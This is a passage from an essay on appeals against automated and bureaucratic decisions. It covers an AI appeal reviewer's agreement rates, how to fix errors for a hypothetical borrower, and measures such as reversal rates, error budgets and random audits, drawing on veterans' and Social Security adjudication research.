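Du and colleagues built a language-model system that predicts what the second reviewer would decide. It identifies the checks that settled similar past disputes and looks for evidence to support them in the new case. If essential evidence is missing, it requests that evidence instead of guessing. In offline tests, a language model alone matched the human reviewers' decisions in 70.8 per cent of cases. This rose to 87.5 per cent when the model could request missing evidence, and to 95.8 per cent with the full system.

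The marketplace then ran the system alongside its live appeals in early 2026. The system matched the human reviewer in 132 of 136 cases, or 97 per cent, although the paper elsewhere gives 96.3 per cent. The published rates imply that it approved 47 sellers, all of whom the human also reinstated, and rejected one whom the human reinstated. In three other cases, it asked for more information when the human had rejected the appeal.

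These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, who can be wrong. If reviewers routinely distrust handwritten invoices from honest small suppliers, a system that copies them will score well and repeat the injustice. The live trial was also small. However, the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and much stronger models are now available.

An AI reviewer would have clear advantages for Aisha. It could read her closing letter on a Sunday night, correct the ratio and rerun the application before the seller lost patience. It could also tell her which document was missing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues more broadly that government agencies could use AI to process masses of claims while courts and legislators use it to examine the resulting decisions. That scrutiny could make an automated reviewer's mistakes easier to find.

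But a second system may repeat the first one's mistake if both draw on the same database. It also cannot take responsibility for setting a rule aside. Where Article 22 gives Aisha a right to human intervention, a fully automated appeal would not satisfy that right.

A sensible division of work would let AI grant appeals and request documents, but leave every final rejection to a human. On the marketplace's figures, this would have removed 47 of the 136 cases, about a third, from the human workload. The organisation would still need to check a sample of the approvals, because people will learn which documents the software accepts and some will forge them.

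### Correct records and unjust results

Now suppose the bank corrects the car loan but also has a written rule against lending to anyone who missed a payment in the past year. Aisha missed one in March, on a day when the bank's own app had failed. The record is accurate and the rule is clear, so a review within the rules will not help her.

Officials near Chennai faced a similar problem with benefits for widows. They repeatedly refused a woman whose husband had disappeared, and others in her position, because they had no death certificates. The women got their cards only after they went as a group to the district's senior official and attracted media attention. If the first official had had written authority to make exceptions, the women might not have needed to protest.

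Aristotle's test of what the rule's authors would have wanted sets a limit on that power. Aisha's case passes, since the bank would hardly have meant to punish customers for its own broken app. Stewart rightly counts an appeal to someone with unlimited discretion as another way for a challenge to fail, because such a reviewer could favour friends over strangers. Requiring written reasons and a second signature for each exception would make favouritism harder to hide. If the bank also published its exceptions, without names, other customers whose payments failed that day would know to ask for one.

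### Taking the case outside the bank

If the bank rejects the appeal, Aisha needs to know who outside the bank can review it. The Spanish law requires a company that rejects a complaint to tell the customer about out-of-court bodies that may help. The bank could also forward rejected appeals to an outside reviewer automatically, as Medicare Advantage insurers must, so that customers don't have to start again.

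External review suits a dispute over what a rule means or whether the bank has treated a group unfairly, but it is a slow way to remove a car loan from a file. An outside reviewer also needs the full record, and the power to bind the bank so that the bank can't ignore the result. Even a court with all the evidence may be unable to help if the law gives the person no claim. Stewart's survey includes six cases against online platforms in which the plaintiffs had full access to the evidence but lost because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for much of what users post.

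### Putting it right for Aisha and for others

Besides admitting the mistake, the bank should rerun Aisha's mortgage application with the correct debts and offer her the interest rate she would have received the first time. If the seller of the house has pulled out, the bank should reimburse her wasted fees. It must also correct the record where the error began and tell any credit agency that received the false figure, or the next bank may refuse her for the same reason.

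The reviewer should then find out why the car loan was still on file. Suppose the car-loan company takes three months to report that a customer has finished paying. The bank can search for everyone it refused during that kind of delay, rerun their applications and write to those who should have been approved. Australia's welfare department did not search for other people affected by the same error after it lost individual Robodebt appeals.

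The search may also find people whom an error helped, such as borrowers whose new debts were recorded late. Those who have bought homes in good faith should normally keep their loans, because withdrawing a mortgage does far more harm than never granting it. The bank can correct their records for future decisions.

An exception made for one person also needs to apply to others in the same position. Karusala and colleagues could not say whether the widows' cards led to a change of policy or remained a favour to the women who had protested. If the bank forgives Aisha's missed payment, it should change the rule for everyone whose payment failed that day, including those who never complained.

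## How to measure whether an appeal route works

Suppose Aisha's bank makes all these changes and reports a year later that its reviewers reversed the original decision in half of the appeals they decided. Like the high rates in Medicare Advantage and at Appeals Centre Europe, this rate could reflect careless first decisions, thorough reviews, or an appeal form so long that only people with excellent cases finish it. A rate of 5 per cent could mean either that the bank makes very few mistakes or that its reviewers routinely agree with the software.

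### Five measures to read together

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate by group | Decisions a group appeals ÷ adverse decisions about that group | Some groups may suffer more wrong decisions than others |
| Reversal rate | Appeals wholly or partly granted ÷ appeals decided | Who appeals, and how strict the reviewers are |
| Time to remedy | Days from the wrong decision until the person has the money, treatment or account | Leaving out cases that are still open |
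| Share of wrong decisions corrected | Wrong decisions reversed ÷ all wrong decisions | Errors that the checkers also miss |
| Repeat errors | Errors with a cause the organisation already knew about ÷ all errors found | Categories too broad to identify a cause |

If 12 per cent of refused applicants appeal overall, but only 3 per cent of those who need an interpreter do, applicants who need an interpreter may have fewer grounds for complaint or may find the process too hard. To tell which, the bank has to check some unappealed refusals in both groups. Organisations often do not publish the figures that outsiders would need. Hennings, a former judge at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, points out in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that the public data do not yet show whether having a representative changes a veteran's result, and thinks that veterans who have a hearing do better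 mainly because of which cases go to one.

Reversal rates are more useful when an organisation breaks them down by reviewer. Greenberg (1984), in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, cites statistics showing that some judges who heard appeals over US Social Security disability benefits reversed 10 per cent of decisions and others 90 per cent. If an office assigns cases at random, a spread like this means that a claimant's chances depend heavily on which judge hears the appeal.

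Time to remedy should run until the person has what the organisation owed them. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford University policy institute SIEPR, reports that disputed claims by American veterans took an average of seven years. It cites an official estimate that 7 per cent of the cases "resolved" in one quarter of 2016 ended because the veteran died waiting. An average over finished cases also leaves out the longest waits. If an agency settles 60 of January's 100 appeals within a month and the other 40 are still open in December, the average for finished cases is still less than a month.

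To count repeat errors, staff have to record in some detail why each decision was wrong. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* proposes a grid for courts that review benefit decisions, with a row for each type of flaw and a column for each judge. Each cell shows how often the court agreed when claimants alleged that flaw in that judge's decisions. High figures down a column suggest a problem with that judge, while high figures across a row suggest a bad policy or form. For example, before 2012, Social Security judges used a digital template with a badly worded paragraph about claimants' credibility. In a single case, the paragraph looked like one judge's mistake, and only courts that kept seeing it could tell that the template was the cause.

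### Estimating the share of wrong decisions corrected

Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applications in a year. Applicants appeal 8,000 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 4,000 of them. The bank then picks 1,000 of the 92,000 unappealed refusals at random and has experienced staff investigate each one. They find that 100 were wrong. If the same rate holds for all 92,000, applicants left about 9,200 wrong refusals unchallenged.

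| Refusals | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 4,000 | 0 (assumed) |
| Not appealed | 92,000 | About 9,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 13,200 |

The appeal route therefore corrects 4,000 of about 13,200 wrong refusals, or 30 per cent, although its reversal rate is 50 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 8.1 to 11.9 per cent for the error rate among unappealed refusals and about 27 to 35 per cent for the share of wrong refusals corrected.

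This estimate assumes that every reversal and every upheld refusal was correct. If 400 of the reversals were mistakes and 400 of the upheld refusals should have been reversed, the route corrected 3,600 of 13,200 wrong refusals, or 27 per cent.

The result also depends on how the staff investigate. If they only reread the file, they will miss mistakes like Aisha's car loan, so they need to contact the applicant and make the same enquiries a good appeal reviewer would. The bank can learn little about small groups from a sample of 1,000. If the sample includes 50 people who needed an interpreter, and five of them were affected by an error, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. The bank should sample more cases from such groups.

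### Using the same staff differently

If the staff who handled the 8,000 appeals had instead reviewed 8,000 randomly chosen unappealed refusals, they would have found about 800 errors, a fifth as many as the appeals corrected. Appeals find more errors because people decide whether to appeal using knowledge of their own lives that the bank's staff don't have. It would therefore be a mistake to close the appeal route to fund random reviews.

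Even a much smaller random check can reveal what caused the errors it finds, which can help the bank correct and prevent many others. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors in the sample came, like Aisha's, from lenders who were slow to report repaid loans. This implies about 3,700 such errors among the unappealed refusals. If the bank searches for everyone it refused during such a delay and finds 6,000 people, reviewing their cases would correct those errors, with more corrections per review than the appeals produced. Getting lenders to report repayments within a day could prevent thousands more errors in the following year.

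Appeals can point to the same cause sooner, but only if the people affected can notice it. An applicant whose risk score was calculated wrongly, for example, sees only a refusal.

### What complaint records can prove

Even without a random check, an organisation's appeal records can show that it makes more mistakes than it promised. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, worked out how for social media platforms. All three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. It uses five quantities:

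- *D* is the number of posts that software removed in one category and period.
- *R* is the number of those removals that the platform reversed after an appeal.
- *F* is the true number of wrong removals, judged by the platform's own rules. Nobody knows it.
- *b* is the error budget, the largest share of wrong removals that the platform said in advance it would accept.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of reversals that did not correct a genuine mistake.

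The main result is that

*F* ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*

Each genuine reversal corresponds to one wrong removal, so there are at least as many wrong removals as genuine reversals. Wrong removals that nobody appealed can only add to the total, so this minimum holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, which is the usual objection to using appeals as evidence. If (1 − ε) × *R* ÷ *D* is greater than *b*, the platform has missed its target.

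The correction ε is necessary because platforms also reverse removals for reasons other than error. The user may have supplied new evidence, the policy may have changed, or a moderator may have restored the post as a goodwill gesture. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform with an error budget of 3 per cent removes a million posts, so it is allowed 30,000 mistakes. It reverses 47,000 of the removals, which means it has missed its target unless more than 36.2 per cent of the reversals did not correct mistakes. The platform can publish this break-even figure and let readers judge whether that many reversals could have had other reasons. It also need not wait for every appeal to arrive, since the count of reversals would pass 30,000 after about 64 per cent of them.

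Appeal records can show that a system is worse than its target, but not that it meets the target. The same calculation works for the bank, which reversed 4,000 of its 100,000 refusals. If the bank had promised to get no more than 3 per cent of refusals wrong, these records would show that it broke the promise, provided more than three-quarters of the reversals were genuine corrections. If it had promised no more than 5 per cent, the records would not show a breach, even though the random check puts the true figure at about 13 per cent.

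Agarwal and colleagues require platforms to make this comparison separately for each policy area, country, language and software version. Suppose a platform removes 900,000 posts as spam and reverses 1 per cent of those removals, and removes 100,000 for nudity and reverses 6 per cent. Together, the reversals come to 1.5 per cent of removals, which is within a budget of 3 per cent even though the nudity reversals exceed it. Careless pooling can also produce a false alarm. If the platform compared all 15,000 reversals with the nudity removals alone, it would appear to have got at least 15 per cent of those removals wrong. The value of ε also varies between categories, so an average across all of them may be far too low for one.

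The organisation being measured controls most of these numbers. A platform can reduce *R* by granting fewer appeals, and so appear to meet its target without correcting any wrong removals. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but it does not require them to set a target in advance. It also lets them define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned, which a platform can raise by rejecting more complaints. The underlying counts may also be unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms' summary reports conflicted with the information they gave in the Commission's public database.

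Comparing reversals with a random audit does not solve this problem. Suppose auditors estimate that the platform made at most 40,000 wrong removals, but it has actually reversed 47,000. Either the audit was wrong or the two counts cover different posts. A platform whose decisions are getting worse will still pass this comparison every time if its audits measure the decline correctly.

### Mashaw's case for managing decisions

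In work from 1973 and 1974, the American law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that welfare agencies should rely less on hearings and more on managing the quality of their first decisions (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, *The New Due Process*, 2026). The Supreme Court had recently ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that states must hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. Mashaw thought hearings suit assertive people who know the programme well and can find and present the relevant facts. Few welfare claimants fitted that description. A study published in 1965 of several hundred people refused aid found only two who knew enough about the hearing process to use it.

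Mashaw's alternative was for an agency to develop ways of measuring whether its decisions are accurate, timely and fair, and to evaluate them continuously. It appears in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) applied this approach to Social Security disability benefits. As Greenberg reports, Mashaw thought lawyers had a "sure instinct for the capillary", because they concentrated on appeals while officials settled most claims uninfluenced by the appeal system. He still wanted people involved in the process, and suggested trying interviews with claimants when officials reconsidered a refusal, and paying for claimants' representation.

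*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) estimates what better decisions would be worth. An average disability award was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding each claim. At those figures, making 1 per cent more decisions correctly would be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify a 60 per cent increase in administrative spending.

Mashaw then explained that this calculation was too simple, because refusing benefits to someone in a coma is a far worse mistake than refusing them to someone with a bad back whose claim is borderline. Close cases are also the hardest to check, because experts disagree about the right answer. Since most claims that reached a hearing were close, he thought hearings served mainly to make the outcome seem legitimate. Staff who check a random sample of the bank's refusals should therefore record how much harm each error did, as well as the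 number of errors.

### A quality programme that did not improve decisions

A large test of Mashaw's proposal took place at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans refused disability benefits. From 1998, a team of specialist lawyers checked randomly chosen draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it. If the programme worked, courts should have found fewer faults in the decisions the lawyers had checked.

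Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 cases at a veterans' appeals board. The board's quality review team had checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of the draft decisions, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. The researchers found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the board's quality review office.

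They traced the failure to the programme's other purpose, producing an accuracy rate for Congress. The board reported that between 91 and 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, and each error its lawyers recorded lowered that figure, so the lawyers were very lenient about what counted as an error. SIEPR reports that when they passed a decision as free of error and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. This reversal rate may overstate how often the lawyers missed errors, since veterans with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The comparison between randomly chosen cases does not have this problem.

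The board's later checks had similar limits. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's auditor, describes lawyers who checked about 300 drafts a month and looked only for "undebatable" errors. They told a judge about an error only if most of the team agreed, and the judge could ignore it. Over three years the court sent back about 80 per cent of the board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the board had not explained its findings properly, though a badly explained refusal may still be correct. The board had not fully analysed what caused its most common errors, so it lacked the part of Mashaw's method most likely to prevent them.

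*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes from the same programme that neither internal management alone nor court orders will make mass decisions accurate. The study is strong evidence against this form of quality control, but it does not show that an agency would fail if it looked for common causes of error and had nothing to gain from a low error count.

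### The reply from defenders of hearings

Greenberg, who ran a Social Security hearing office and so had a professional stake in hearings, called Mashaw's book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy". Greenberg thought claimants needed more protection from officials, and that the inconsistent results came from a vague law. Greenberg wanted to keep hearings before a judge and have the agency's Appeals Council publish rulings that would govern later cases. An appeal could then help people who never appealed, which weakens Mashaw's objection that appeals reach too few claims.

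Greenberg also suggested a less flattering explanation for the judges' high reversal rates. If Greenberg was right, the reversals helped keep a bad system popular, because strict first decisions reassured taxpayers and generous appeal decisions satisfied the claimants angry enough to persist. The agency could afford those generous decisions because so many other claimants gave up.

*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the best reply to Mashaw, accepts much of his arithmetic. It estimates that in 2015 federal courts corrected at most six or seven errors for each Social Security judge, who would typically decide more than 500 cases a year. The agency paid $38 million in fees to the lawyers of claimants who won in court, enough to hire 18 per cent more judges. If the lighter workload had led each judge to make seven fewer errors, claimants would have been better off.

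An agency's own checkers have to apply its policies, so they will mark a decision as correct even when the policy behind it is wrong. An internal audit of the Dutch tax office would have approved the demand for €27,554 over a shortfall of €77.32, because the rule required it. An outside court can reject the policy itself, but its independence doesn't make this likely. The Dutch courts took years to do so.

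Political scientists compare random checks to police patrols and complaints to fire alarms. Complaint systems take little effort to run because the people affected do most of the monitoring, but people don't complain about mistakes in their own favour. David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, granted benefits in 1,280 of the 1,284 cases he decided in a year. The agency generally could not appeal against its own judges' awards, and the claimants who received them had no reason to. His conduct came to light when a whistleblower went to the Wall Street Journal, and he later admitted taking kickbacks from a lawyer. A random check of his awards could have exposed him years earlier.

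People also fail to object when they are the ones losing. Marcus and colleagues cite a study of default judgments, which courts enter when the person being sued does not respond. Even in a court with quality controls, more than 10 per cent of these judgments had legal defects that should have prevented them or substantially reduced the sum. Marcus and colleagues would keep hearings, but have judges draw out the facts from people without lawyers and have courts monitor their own errors. At the veterans' board, an outside body could choose the sample and define what counts as an error. The board's lawyers would then have no reason to overlook errors, and could investigate why judges kept making the same ones.
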